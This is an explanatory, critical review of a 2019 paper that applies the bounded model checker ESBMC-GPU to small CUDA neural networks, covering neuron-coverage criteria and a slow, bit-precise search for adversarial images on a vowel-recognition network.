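# Lucas Cordeiro's 2019 work on bounded model checking of neural networks in CUDA

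## The 2019 paper and how its verifier works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. It runs as a computer program that multiplies and adds arrays of numbers in loops, usually on a graphics processor. In *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA*, Sena, Bessa and colleagues (2019) analyzed this program, whereas most attempts to prove something about a network write the function as equations over ideal numbers. They applied a software verifier to networks written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its graphics processors. A software verifier searches all the inputs a program could receive for one that breaks a stated condition. For an image classifier, the inputs of interest are adversarial cases, which are images that the network labels differently from a similar image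 it labels correctly.

A program includes details that the equations leave out, especially rounding, but it is also harder to reason about. The method is therefore slower but more faithful to what actually runs, and the main question about it is whether the added fidelity justifies the lost speed.

### Authors and aim

Luiz Sena, Iury Bessa and Edjard Mota worked at the Federal University of Amazonas in Manaus, Mikhail Gadelha at the SIDIA institute in the same city, and Lucas Cordeiro at the University of Manchester. They posted a preprint in July 2019 and published the paper on 19 November in the proceedings of SBESC, the Brazilian Symposium on Computing Systems Engineering. Eddie de Lima Filho co-wrote an earlier paper on the verifier and the 2020 successor to this one, but was not an author of the 2019 paper.

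Before he worked on neural networks, Cordeiro developed the verifier ESBMC, a checker for C programs. He began it as a doctoral researcher at Southampton and presented it in 2009. According to *ESBMC*, a survey of the tool's history by Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), he then founded a software verification laboratory at the Federal University of Amazonas before moving to Manchester.

The paper's stated ultimate goal is to formally ensure that AI-based applications are safe. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, only in stating this goal, and its method doesn't depend on that paper. Its narrower, practical motivation is that neural networks already help with medical diagnosis and driving, and a network might classify a slightly disturbed image of a red traffic light as green. Other groups had verified networks as mathematical objects or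 generated tests for them, and one group had translated a network into an ordinary program for analysis. Sena and colleagues wanted to check the CUDA implementation itself.

*Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (Sena, Alves and colleagues, 2020), the successor to the 2019 paper, makes a fuller case for doing so. Equations over integers or real numbers cannot express operations on individual bits, and moving a network onto a graphics processor can introduce new errors. The 2020 paper cites earlier findings of numerical errors in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and of disagreements between networks and their quantized versions, which store each number in fewer bits.

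### From a neuron to a formula

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons. They consist of successive layers, and each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. For inputs $i_0, \dots, i_n$, weights $w_0, \dots, w_n$ and a constant $b$, the bias, the sum is

$$u = \sum_{j=0}^{n} w_j i_j + b.$$

This is the neuron's activation potential. An activation function then turns it into the neuron's output. All the 2019 experiments used the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

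$$\mathcal{N}(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Take a neuron with three inputs, weights 0.5, −1 and 2, and a bias of 0.25. On the inputs (1, 0, 1) its activation potential is 2.75 and its output about 0.94. The sum, written as a program with a claim about it at the end, looks like this:

```c
float w[3] = {0.5, -1.0, 2.0};
float u = 0.25;                 // the bias
for (int j = 0; j < 3; j++)
    u = u + w[j] * x[j];
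assert(u < 2.5);
```

An assert gives a condition that must hold when execution reaches that line. Running the program checks the condition for one value of `x`. A verifier instead lets `x` take any value of its type, and the user restricts those values with an assume, in this case that each input lies between 0 and 1. Sena and colleagues define assume as a call that loops forever if its condition is false and otherwise returns without changing anything. An input outside the range therefore never reaches the assertion.

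Bounded model checking (BMC) turns such a program into one logical formula. It replaces the loop with copies of its body, up to some limit, and gives every assignment a fresh variable name. It then adds the assumptions and the *negation* of the assertion. With three copies, the example becomes

$$u_0 = 0.25,\quad u_1 = u_0 + 0.5x_0,\quad u_2 = u_1 - x_1,\quad u_3 = u_2 + 2x_2,$$
$$0 \le x_0, x_1, x_2 \le 1,\quad u_3 \ge 2.5.$$

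An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas over numbers, bit-vectors or arrays have a solution, then checks the formula. Any solution is a set of inputs that violates the assertion. The solver finds one, (1, 0, 1), and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. If the assertion were `u < 3`, the formula would have no solution, because no permitted input makes the sum exceed 2.75.

For programs in general, the 2020 paper by Sena and colleagues writes the formula for limit $k$ as

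$$B(k) \Leftrightarrow I(s_1) \land \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1}) \land \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} \neg\phi(s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of the program's variables at step $i$, $I$ defines the permitted starting states, $T$ defines which states can follow a given state, and $\phi$ is the property. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some execution within the limit violates the property.

The solver does not have to treat numbers as ideal real numbers. The formulas in the 2019 experiments used arrays and bit-vectors (finite strings of bits like those a computer stores). A small program in the 2020 paper shows where this could matter. It multiplies pixel values between 0 and 255 by 1/255 and asserts that the results lie between 0 and 1. This is clearly true over the real numbers, but the standard 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 1/255 exactly, and the nearest number it can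 represent is slightly too large. Multiplying that number by 255, the largest pixel value, gives about 1.00000006, which the computer rounds to 1, so the assertion narrowly holds. A bit-precise verifier accounts for this rounding, which a proof over the real numbers would leave out.

### Raising the limit

In plain BMC, the user chooses the limit. If it is too small, the verifier can miss a violation that needs more passes through a loop. If it is far too large, the formula may exhaust the machine's memory. Incremental BMC starts with a low limit and raises it, by default one step at a time. Sena and colleagues perform two checks at each limit.

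In the first, the verifier looks for a violation. It cuts off every loop after $k$ copies and inserts an unwinding assumption there. Morse, Cordeiro and colleagues explain in *Handling Unbounded Loops with ESBMC 1.20* that this assumption is the loop's termination condition. It excludes executions that would need more passes, so any violation the verifier finds is real.

If none turns up, the second check finds out whether the limit was high enough. It turns the unwinding assumptions into assertions and tests only those, since the first check has already dealt with the rest. In the notation of the 2020 paper it asks whether

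$$F(k) \Leftrightarrow I(s_1) \land \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1}) \land \neg\psi(s_k)$$

has a solution, where $\psi$ holds once no loop has passes left to run. If there is no solution, every loop is fully unrolled and the property holds for all permitted inputs. Otherwise $k$ goes up and both checks start again. The 2019 experiments let this continue until time or memory ran out. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms*, part of the tool's current documentation, describes the same two checks with a default maximum of 50. (The survey by Dantas and colleagues uses "incremental BMC" for something further, keeping the solver's intermediate results from one limit to the next. The 2019 paper describes only the growing limit.)

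For the three-input neuron, the procedure starts with one copy of the loop body. At the cut, `j` equals 1, but the unwinding assumption requires `j` to be at least 3. The assumption is false for every input, so the formula has no solution and the first check cannot report a violation, even though a violating input exists. The second check finds that the loop is unfinished, and the limit rises to 2, where the same thing happens. At a limit of 3, the assumption is true, the formula becomes the one given earlier, and the solver can return (1, 0, 1).

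CPROVER's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, from the manual of the related checker CBMC, describes this effect for an assertion placed after a loop of 10,000 passes: with a small limit, execution never reaches the assertion. (CBMC counts evaluations of the loop condition rather than passes through the body, so by its convention the neuron's loop needs a limit of 4.)

In a feedforward network, where data moves through the layers once and in order, the layer sizes determine how many passes every loop takes, and an assertion about the final classification comes after all the loops. The verifier therefore cannot find a misclassification until the limit covers the longest loop. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a result that Sena and colleagues report. The images in the paper's experiments had 25 pixels, so each weighted sum in the first layer takes 25 passes. If the limit rises by one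 at a time, the verifier goes through at least 24 rounds in which it cannot find an adversarial case. Those rounds probably take little computing time, since their formulas contradict themselves at once, but raising the limit mostly just finds a number that the programmer could have read off the layer sizes.

In other programs, the number of loop passes can depend on the input, and incremental BMC can then find a short counterexample at a low limit, long before it needs the full formula. A low limit can also reveal errors inside a loop, such as an out-of-range array index, in neural networks as well as other programs. But the command that Sena and colleagues used to search for misclassified images switched off the checks for array bounds, pointers and division by zero.

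Because the loop lengths are fixed, the loops can in principle always be fully unrolled. Given enough time and memory, the search therefore ends with either a counterexample or a proof that the property holds for every permitted input.

### CUDA programs and Nvidia's libraries

ESBMC on its own handled C and C++. A CUDA program also contains kernels, functions that many threads on the graphics processor (GPU) run at once, and the result can depend on the order in which those threads act. *SMT-based context-bounded model checking for CUDA programs* (Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2016) presented ESBMC-GPU, an extension that handles this. It maps each GPU thread to an ordinary C thread and goes through the possible orders one by one, building a separate formula for each. To limit the number of orders, it skips those that lead to a state already covered and reduces the threads to two,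 on the reasoning that two are enough to expose a conflict over shared memory.

Monteiro, Alves and colleagues (2017), in *ESBMC-GPU*, give an example with two threads and an array of length two. Each thread should write its own number into its own slot, but a stray `+ 1` in the index makes the second thread write past the end of the array. ESBMC-GPU detects the error, but GPUVerify, another verification tool, does not. Across 154 CUDA programs, ESBMC-GPU gave the right answer for about 85% and took 790 seconds, while the next best tool, GKLEE, gave the right answer for 72% and took 105 seconds. ESBMC-GPU therefore already traded speed for accuracy before anyone applied it to neural networks.

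Programmers seldom write out the loop in the neuron example when they write neural network code. They call Nvidia's cuBLAS library for matrix arithmetic and its cuDNN library for operations specific to neural networks, such as activation functions. This is a problem for a verifier that works on source code, because it needs the source of whatever the program calls, and Nvidia does not publish the source of cuBLAS. Eleutheriou, in *Checking Memory Safety of CUDA Kernels*, avoids this problem by analysing Nvidia's intermediate assembly code. Sena and colleagues wrote operational models, which are simplified source code that replaces the library during verification.

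ESBMC-GPU already had such models for basic CUDA functions. Pereira and colleagues describe the one for `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the graphics processor. The model checks that the requested size is positive, calls C's `malloc`, and then checks that the result is a valid pointer. It does not distinguish between the several kinds of memory on a real graphics processor. For cuBLAS and cuDNN, the group used Nvidia's documentation to identify what each function requires and guarantees, then wrote code with the same logic and output. They left out steps with nothing to verify, such as printing to the screen.

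The central model is the one for `cublasSgemm`, which multiplies two matrices. In the 2020 version by Sena and colleagues it amounts to this, with ordinary arithmetic in place of that paper's fixed-point operations:

```
for each row x of A
    for each column y of B
        sum = 0
        for each position z along the row
            sum = sum + A[x][z] * B[z][y]
        C[x][y] = sum
```

If row $x$ of $A$ holds the weights of neuron $x$ and $B$ is a single column of inputs, then $C$ holds the weighted sums for a whole layer. The innermost loop computes the same sum as the neuron example, without the bias. The network in the 2019 experiments has 25 inputs and layers of five, four and five neurons, so a single pass takes 165 multiplications, and the verifier encodes each one bit by bit in the solver's formula.

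The listing printed in the 2019 paper is faulty. It sets `sum` to zero only once, at the start, so each entry of the result would include everything added before it. If a second neuron with all three weights equal to 1 joined the first, the weighted sums without biases on the inputs (1, 0, 1) should be 2.5 and 2, but this error would make the second one 4.5. The listing also never resets its loop counters, and its matrix indices are wrong. These errors are probably in the printed version and not in the software, because even a two-by-two multiplication would have exposed them, and the group did compare its models with the real libraries.

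That comparison matters because a verdict about the program is only as reliable as the stand-ins used to reach it. Pereira and colleagues had left conformance testing, which systematically compares a model's behaviour with the original's, to future work. Sena and colleagues carried it out for cuBLAS and cuDNN, building their image recognition benchmark partly for this purpose, and describe the comparison as exhaustive. According to the 2020 paper, they ran both versions on various fixed sets of data and checked that the results agreed. Such tests would catch a wrong index or a missing reset, but they cannot establish agreement on every input, and small disagreements matter for a bit-precise method. Floating-point addition, for example, gives slightly different results in different orders. The model adds its products from first to last, while a library on a graphics processor may divide a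 sum among threads and combine the parts in a different order.

The activation functions raise similar doubts. The 2019 verification takes the sigmoid from a lookup table, which Sena and colleagues acknowledge is less accurate than computing it. The 2020 paper includes a model of `cudnnActivationForward`, the cuDNN function that applies an activation function to a whole layer. As described, the function uses two scaling factors, alpha and beta, to blend the new result with the value already in the output array. The listing instead multiplies the input by alpha, applies the sigmoid and multiplies the result by beta, so a caller who sets alpha to 1 and beta to 0 to get only the new result would receive zeros. This too may be only an error in the printed version, but it shows how easily a model can differ from the function it replaces.

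The models also determine which networks the method can handle. The 2019 paper states that it can verify any network written in CUDA with these two libraries. The 2020 paper specifies that the models cover what a multilayer perceptron needs, with sigmoid and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) as activation functions. Support for convolution, the main operation in most image recognition networks, came later in Li (2023), *Safety Verification of CUDA and Deep Neural Networks*, a Manchester master's thesis supervised by Cordeiro. By then ESBMC-GPU had stopped working because C++ and the system libraries had changed. Li moved the CUDA models to the current ESBMC and wrote new cuDNN models for convolution and activation functions. ESBMC now lists CUDA among the languages it supports.

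## Checking how much of the network a set of images exercises

Both of the 2019 experiments used the same small network, which recognizes vowels in images of 5×5 pixels and has five outputs, one per vowel. Sena and colleagues trained it on 100 images of vowels with noise and 100 images of non-vowels. They used backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors on labelled examples.

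The first experiment used criteria from software testing to measure how many of the network's neurons the training images exercise. It did not look for misclassified images.

### From conditions in code to neurons

Software testers use coverage criteria to judge whether a set of tests is thorough. The simplest, statement coverage, requires the tests to collectively run every line of the program. NASA developed a stricter criterion for safety-critical software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the avionics standard DO-178C requires. When a decision depends on several true-or-false conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

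Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a decision that is true when (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. Four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

In tests 1 and 2, every condition and the decision already take both values. But all three conditions change at once, so these two tests don't show which one affected the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. The decision changes within each of these pairs.

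Statement coverage is nearly useless for a neural network because a single image runs almost all of the code. One early substitute was neuron coverage, which *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines as activating every hidden neuron at least once. A handful of training images can achieve that, so Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Their criteria compare two inputs to check whether a change in one layer accompanies a change in the next.

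### The four covering methods

Sena and colleagues call these criteria covering methods and define them more cleanly in their 2020 paper than in 2019. They write $n_{k,l}$ for neuron $k$ in layer $l$.

A sign change occurs when a neuron's activation potential is negative for one input and zero or positive for the other. A value change occurs when the sign stays the same but the two potentials satisfy a chosen test $g$, for example that the first divided by the second is at least $d$. A distance change occurs when no neuron in a layer changes sign but the layer's potentials together satisfy a second test $h$, such as a minimum Euclidean distance between the two sets of values. In 2020 Sena and colleagues set $d$ to 1 and the minimum distance to 0.1.

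The four methods combine two kinds of change in the earlier layer with two kinds of change in a later neuron:

| | Later neuron changes sign | Later neuron changes value only |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one earlier neuron changes sign | Sign-Sign (SS-Cover) | Sign-Value (SV-Cover) |
| No earlier neuron changes sign, but the layer has a distance change | Distance-Sign (DS-Cover) | Distance-Value (DV-Cover) |

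In symbols, let $S_l$ be the set of neurons in layer $l$ that change sign between the two inputs. SS-Cover holds for the pair $n_{i,l}$ and $n_{k,l+1}$ when

$$S_l = \{n_{i,l}\} \quad \text{and} \quad n_{k,l+1} \in S_{l+1}.$$

DS-Cover holds for $n_{k,l+1}$ when layer $l$ passes the test $h$ and

$$S_l = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad n_{k,l+1} \in S_{l+1}.$$

SV-Cover and DV-Cover replace the sign change in $n_{k,l+1}$ with a value change. In the 2019 version of their work, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues call the two distance criteria value-sign and value-value coverage.

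The 2019 paper illustrates the methods on a network with two inputs and layers of three, two and one neurons. These are the activation potentials for four inputs, here lettered A to D:

| Neuron | A: (1, −3) | B: (1, −1) | C: (1, −1.2) | D: (1, −7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{1,1}$ | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| $n_{2,1}$ | −1.80 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −4.60 |
| $n_{3,1}$ | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −1.70 |
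| $n_{1,2}$ | −0.79 | 0.51 | 0.38 | −3.39 |
| $n_{2,2}$ | −1.370 | 0.090 | −0.056 | −4.290 |
| $n_{1,3}$ | −1.417 | 0.353 | 0.176 | −4.957 |

Inputs A and B give an example of SS-Cover. In the first layer only $n_{3,1}$ changes sign, from −0.50 to 0.10. Both second-layer neurons also change sign, so $n_{3,1}$ forms a covered pair with each of them.

Between inputs B and C, no first-layer neuron changes sign, but the layer's potentials move by a Euclidean distance of 0.18, above the minimum of 0.1. In the second layer, $n_{2,2}$ changes sign, from 0.090 to −0.056, so it meets DS-Cover. No other second-layer neuron changes sign, and the output neuron, $n_{1,3}$, falls from 0.353 to 0.176 without crossing zero. The ratio of those two values is about 2, so $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{1,3}$ form a pair that meets SV-Cover.

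No neuron changes sign between A and D. The first layer moves by a distance of 3.6 and $n_{1,2}$ goes from −0.79 to −3.39, so this is a case of DV-Cover if $g$ counts that as a value change. With the ratio test and $d = 1$, the result depends on the order of the inputs. Dividing D's value by A's gives 4.3, which passes, but the reverse gives 0.23, which fails. Sun and colleagues avoid this in their version of the ratio test by also accepting ratios below $1/d$.

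The 2020 paper describes the example as a sigmoid network, but the table's numbers cannot come from one. In the slides for their 2019 conference talk, Sena and colleagues give the weights and describe the activation as linear, so each neuron passes on its potential unchanged. Neuron $n_{1,2}$ has weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 and a bias of 0.7. Because sigmoid outputs are always positive, its potential in a sigmoid network would exceed 0.7 and could never change sign.

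The same weights show that SS-Cover can count a pair as covered even when the earlier neuron's change alone would not flip the later neuron's sign. MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, but SS-Cover only requires the other neurons to keep their signs, so their values can change. This weakens Sun and colleagues' reading of a covered pair as evidence that the earlier neuron's sign change affects the later neuron independently, as in MC/DC. Between A and B, $n_{1,2}$ rises by 1.30, but $n_{3,1}$ contributes only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of that. If $n_{3,1}$ had changed alone, $n_{1,2}$ would have risen from −0.79 to −0.37 and stayed negative.

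This matters less with ReLU, the activation function on which Sun and colleagues based their definition of sign. A ReLU neuron whose potential stays negative outputs zero both times, so it cannot contribute to the change. The vowel network consists of sigmoid neurons, which have no such cutoff at zero. Potentials of −0.1 and 0.1 give outputs of 0.475 and 0.525.

### Testing the training set

For each covering method, Sena and colleagues asserted that the images cover a minimum share of the network:

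$$\frac{\text{covered neurons}}{\text{all neurons}} \geq P, \qquad P = 80\%.$$

The 200 training images failed this test under all four methods. Checking all 200 took about 20 minutes on average, and checking a single pair took a few seconds. Sena and colleagues report only that coverage did not exceed 80%, so it could have been anywhere from near zero to 80%.

Cordeiro and his coauthors work through one pair of images, a clean "U" and a noisy "U". Between the two, only $n_{1,1}$ changes sign in the first layer (from −1.89 to 4.62), only $n_{4,2}$ in the second (from 0.57 to −2.03), and only $n_{5,3}$ in the third (from −0.56 to 3.36). This gives two SS-covered pairs, $n_{1,1}$ with $n_{4,2}$ and $n_{4,2}$ with $n_{5,3}$. The pairs contain three of the 14 neurons, or 21%, far below the required 80%.

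Attribution to a single neuron is reasonable in this case because the sigmoid output of $n_{1,1}$ rises from 0.13 to 0.99, while the other four first-layer outputs each change by less than 0.05.

The percentage depends on what one counts. The formula in the 2020 paper adds up covered pairs, which would give 2 out of 14, or 14%. Sun and colleagues instead divide the covered pairs by all possible pairs. Excluding the inputs, this network has 40 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, so the same two images would cover 5%.

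For DS-Cover and DV-Cover, the 2020 formula counts only the later neuron in each pair. Just nine of the 14 neurons have another layer of neurons before them. If the program counted this way, coverage could therefore never exceed 64%, and no set of images could pass. Counting both neurons in each pair, as in the "U" example, would remove that limit.

The size of the network is also uncertain. The layer sizes of five, four and five come from the table for the "U" pair. The 2020 paper gives the architecture as 25×10×4×5, with ten neurons in the first layer, but prints the same table and the same count of 14. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), which uses the same benchmark, also gives 25×10×4×5. If five neurons are missing from the table, the total is 19 and coverage is at most 16%. Coverage would be lower still if any of the missing neurons changed sign,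 because $n_{1,1}$ would then no longer be the only neuron in its layer to do so.

Setting the value-change threshold to $d = 1$ can count a tiny change and miss a larger one. With the clean "U" first, second-layer neuron $n_{2,2}$ counts as having changed value because its potential went from 5.33 to 5.26, a ratio of 1.01. Neuron $n_{1,2}$ does not count, although its potential went from −3.86 to −9.31. An unchanged potential would also count, since its ratio is exactly 1. Sun and colleagues used thresholds of 2 for sign-value coverage and 5 for value-value coverage in their experiments. The 2019 paper does not state its threshold, so this problem may affect only the 2020 results.

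### Fixed inputs and what coverage measures

Sena and colleagues expected these checks to be fast because the inputs are fixed. Each variable in the bounded model checking formula then has only one possible value, so the solver has nothing to search for and the verifier in effect runs the program on known images.

Verifying the code is a slow way to check how much of the network the images exercise. By the layer sizes in the table, passing all 200 images through the network takes 33,000 multiplications. An ordinary program could do that and compare all 19,900 pairs of images in well under a second. Running the CUDA program would also be more faithful than verifying it, since it would use Nvidia's real libraries instead of operational models. The only benefit of verification in this experiment is therefore to show that ESBMC-GPU can express and evaluate the four properties.

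A failed coverage test is also easy to misread. Sena and colleagues describe covering methods as measuring "how adversarial" two images are for the network's neurons, but the definitions include neither the network's answer nor the images' similarity. The fifth of the five outputs is the highest for both the clean and the noisy "U". If the highest output determines the label, the network labels both images the same, even though they cover two pairs of neurons.

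Coverage indicates how thorough a set of tests is. The training images failed to reach 80%, so they leave many of the network's possible internal changes untried. Reaching or missing that threshold does not show whether the network is robust.

Results from Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference. They generated tests for networks that recognize handwritten digits, and recorded coverage separately from the share of test pairs that were adversarial. One network reached 99.7% sign-sign coverage, with 18.9% of the pairs adversarial. Another reached 99.4%, with 7.1% adversarial. On a network for small color photographs, coverage was above 90% and about 84% of the generated tests were adversarial. Coverage was high in all three cases, while the share of adversarial tests varied more than tenfold. (That share depends partly on how the tests were generated, so it is not a pure measure of robustness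 either.)

Such criteria are most useful for guiding the search for new tests. Sun and colleagues did this with linear programming, which finds a suitable input if one exists for a given pattern of active neurons, but does not work with sigmoids. They also used a search that follows the network's gradients, which can handle sigmoids and much larger networks but may miss suitable inputs. The 2019 version of ESBMC-GPU could not generate tests from the covering methods, and Sena and colleagues left this for future work.

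A verifier is more useful when the inputs are not fixed, because it can also prove that no suitable input exists. In 2020 Sena and colleagues tested this on a toy network with two inputs, looking for inputs within a given range that would raise coverage to at least 50%. The verifier found such inputs for SV-Cover and ruled them out for the other three methods.

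## Searching for misclassified images

In the 2019 paper's second experiment, Sena and colleagues search for adversarial cases with a procedure they call checkNN. A user supplies the network's weights and biases, an image of a vowel and a distance limit, γ. The verifier then looks for an image within that distance of the supplied image that the network labels as a different vowel.

### The checkNN procedure

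In outline, the program that the verifier analyzes looks like this:

```c
float x[25];                          // 25 undetermined pixels
assume(distance(x, vowel) <= gamma);
run_network(x, out);                  // matrix products and sigmoids
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++)
    if (i != D)
        assert(!(out[D] < V && out[i] > V));
```

`D` is the position of the correct vowel's output and `V` is a threshold. The distance between two images $P$ and $Q$ is Euclidean,

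$$\delta(P,Q) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{25} (p_i - q_i)^2},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are normalized pixel values, presumably from 0 to 1. The assume statement discards every image farther than γ from the chosen vowel. Among the rest, the verifier reports a misclassification if, for some wrong vowel $i$,

$$(n_{D,3} < V) \land (n_{i,3} > V).$$

In words, the correct output has fallen below the threshold and a wrong one has risen above it. An image that meets this condition is a real error under the usual rule that the highest output decides the label, since a wrong output must then exceed the correct one. But the condition misses other errors. The 2019 paper gives no value for $V$, so these made-up outputs assume 0.5:

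| Correct output | Highest wrong output | What happens to the label | Does checkNN report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | changes to the wrong vowel | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | changes to the wrong vowel | no |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | changes to the wrong vowel | no |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | stays the same, but no output passes the threshold | no |

The last row matters because half of the training images were not vowels. The network should presumably give low outputs for those images, so if a slightly altered vowel produces only low outputs, the network has classified it as a non-vowel. A driver would care if a network failed to recognize a traffic light, as well as if it labeled a red light green.

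The clean "U" from the coverage experiment already seems close to this state. Its output neuron has a potential of −0.56, which gives an output of only 0.36. If $V$ is 0.5, half of the misclassification condition holds before the verifier changes any pixels.

Sena's later master's dissertation on the same vowel data, *Automated Verification and Refutation of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), avoids the threshold by requiring the correct output to be higher than every other output. This catches the errors in the second and third rows.

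### Fourteen runs

Sena and colleagues ran checkNN 14 times on an 8-core, 3.4 GHz machine with 24 GB of memory. They tried four of the five vowels, leaving out "I":

| Vowel | Distance limits γ | Processor time in hours, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 4, 8, 6 |
| E | 0.5, 0.7, 1.5, 3.0 | 25, 25, 14, 12 |
| U | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 6, 5, 20, 19 |
| A | 1.0, 1.5 | 63, 63 |

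The 14 runs took 271 hours in total, with an average of about 19 hours and a median of 13. The two runs on "A" account for almost half of the total. For "E", the time falls as γ grows, so a wider search does not always take longer. Perhaps the solver finds a misclassified image sooner when the region contains more of them, but solver times are erratic and 14 runs are too few to tell.

Sena and colleagues report finding adversarial cases for different vowels and distances, but they report no run that proved robustness. They don't say how many of the 14 runs produced a counterexample, and the results table has no column for the verdict.

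The abstract's count of 28 adversarial cases adds to the confusion. The abstract in the SBESC proceedings gives the same number without explanation, and the slides for the conference talk show the same 14 runs. A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample, so 28 cases would require either two per run or more runs than the table lists.

The slides show some of the images the verifier found. In one set, the network labels "U" as "O" at γ = 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which matches the four "U" runs in the table. In the other, it labels "E" as "O" at γ = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The table lists those limits for "O" instead of "E", so either the slides or the table probably has the wrong letter.

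If the verifier finds a counterexample at a small γ, searching the same vowel at a larger γ reveals little. The image it found for "U" at 0.3 also lies within 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 of the same "U", so the outcome of the other three "U" runs, which took 44 hours in total, was already certain. Lowering γ would have been more informative, because the verifier would either find a closer adversarial case or prove that none exists within that distance, apart from the kinds of error that the threshold condition misses.

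Sena later obtained such proofs on this data by checking fixed-point versions of the vowel network, written in C. In one set of tests, 22 of 75 runs proved the network safe for the region being checked. The 2019 experiment has no comparable result, so it shows only that the verifier can find errors.

### What the distance limit allows

An adversarial case is interesting only if the altered image still looks like the original letter. Sena and colleagues say in their talk that adversarial cases differ from ordinary errors because a human can easily label them correctly. Whether the 14 searches meet this condition depends on γ.

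With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 allows a change of 0.1 in all 25 pixels, or of 0.5 in one pixel. A limit of 1 allows one pixel to go from black to white. A limit of 3.5, the largest in the experiment, allows twelve pixels, almost half the image, to flip between black and white.

Sena and colleagues give one example of the distance between vowels, 2.449 for "A" and "O". This is the square root of 6, so the two letters probably differ in six black-or-white pixels. A search around "O" with γ = 2.5 or 3.5 therefore includes a perfect "A", though the paper does not discuss this. A network that correctly labels this image "A" would violate the assertion, because its "O" output should be low and its "A" output high. Since a perfect classifier would fail both tests, a violation in either is not evidence that the network is fragile.

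The same problem begins at smaller distances. The midpoint between the two letters is 1.22 from each. At γ = 1.5, the search around either letter includes images more than 60% of the way to the other, and their correct label is unclear. This affects one more "O" run and one of the 63-hour runs on "A".

If the slides are right and the supposed "O" runs started from "E", the argument depends on the distances from "E" to the other vowels, which neither the paper nor the slides give. A limit of 3.5 would still be hard to defend, since it allows twice as many flipped pixels as the number that differ between "A" and "O".

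The runs with small limits are better evidence. The "U" that the network labels "O" at γ = 0.3 differs from the original by at most 0.06 per pixel if the change is spread evenly, or by 0.3 in a single pixel. A person would still read it as a "U", so the network has failed, but its output for even the clean "U" is only 0.36. Sena and colleagues acknowledge that training on only 200 images probably made adversarial cases easy to find.

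### Why the search is slow

Sena and colleagues attribute the long running times to the logic of the formulas, which combines arrays with bit-vectors. In this logic, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about a thousand one-bit products and the additions to combine them. The solver has to work through every multiplication in the network this way for an unknown image. Over the real numbers, a known weight times an unknown pixel is a single linear term, which solvers handle much more easily.

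Using the Euclidean distance probably adds to the verification time. It involves squaring 25 unknown differences, and a product of two unknowns is harder to analyze than an unknown times a constant. Sena later limited the change in each pixel separately, which needs only an upper and a lower bound per pixel, and noted that regions defined this way tend to make verification faster.

For comparison, Sena and colleagues cite DLV, a tool based on linear real arithmetic that Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues presented in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). According to the 2019 paper, DLV found adversarial cases in 12-layer networks in a few seconds to 20 minutes, but this combines results from two different networks. DLV took up to several minutes per image on the 12-layer network, which recognizes handwritten digits, and from seconds to 20 minutes on another network, which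 classifies small color photographs.

The digit network has 600,810 parameters, and the vowel network has 179, based on the layer sizes in the 2019 paper. Huang and colleagues used a laptop with 8 GB of memory, a third of what the vowel experiment had.

Arithmetic is only part of the reason. DLV also searches much less of the space. It selects the neurons whose values are furthest from their layer's average and changes only those, in fixed steps. For the digits, it changed at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. It then continues the search in deeper layers with finer steps. Huang and colleagues show that such a search is exhaustive if the steps are small enough that no change of label between two neighboring points can go undetected, but they say that computing such steps is impractical.

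In a small example from their paper, a network with two inputs decides whether a point lies above or below a curve. DLV tested one point and its eight neighbors on a grid with a spacing of 1, and all nine had the same label, although the label changed elsewhere in the square. DLV found a change only when it repeated the search in the first hidden layer.

This supports part of Sena and colleagues' defense. They argue that their search is slow because it is bit-precise and covers noise in every pixel, whereas faster tools do not fully explore the noise. They call an average of 19 hours reasonable for a method that "exhaustively verifies all possible adversarial cases".

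An exhaustive search matters only when it finds no misclassified image. If a tool returns one, anyone can run the network on it and see the error. DLV itself turns each candidate into an image and runs the network to get the label, so rounding in the actual program affects DLV's results too, even though its solver works with real numbers. Huang and colleagues describe their method as working directly with the network's code.

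ESBMC-GPU should have an advantage in proving that no adversarial case exists, because a coarse grid or idealized arithmetic could give false assurance there. DLV also gives safety verdicts, for example for digits when it changed up to 40 values in the first hidden layer. The 2019 experiment includes no proofs, so it shows the computing effort that bit-precise search requires but doesn't demonstrate this advantage.

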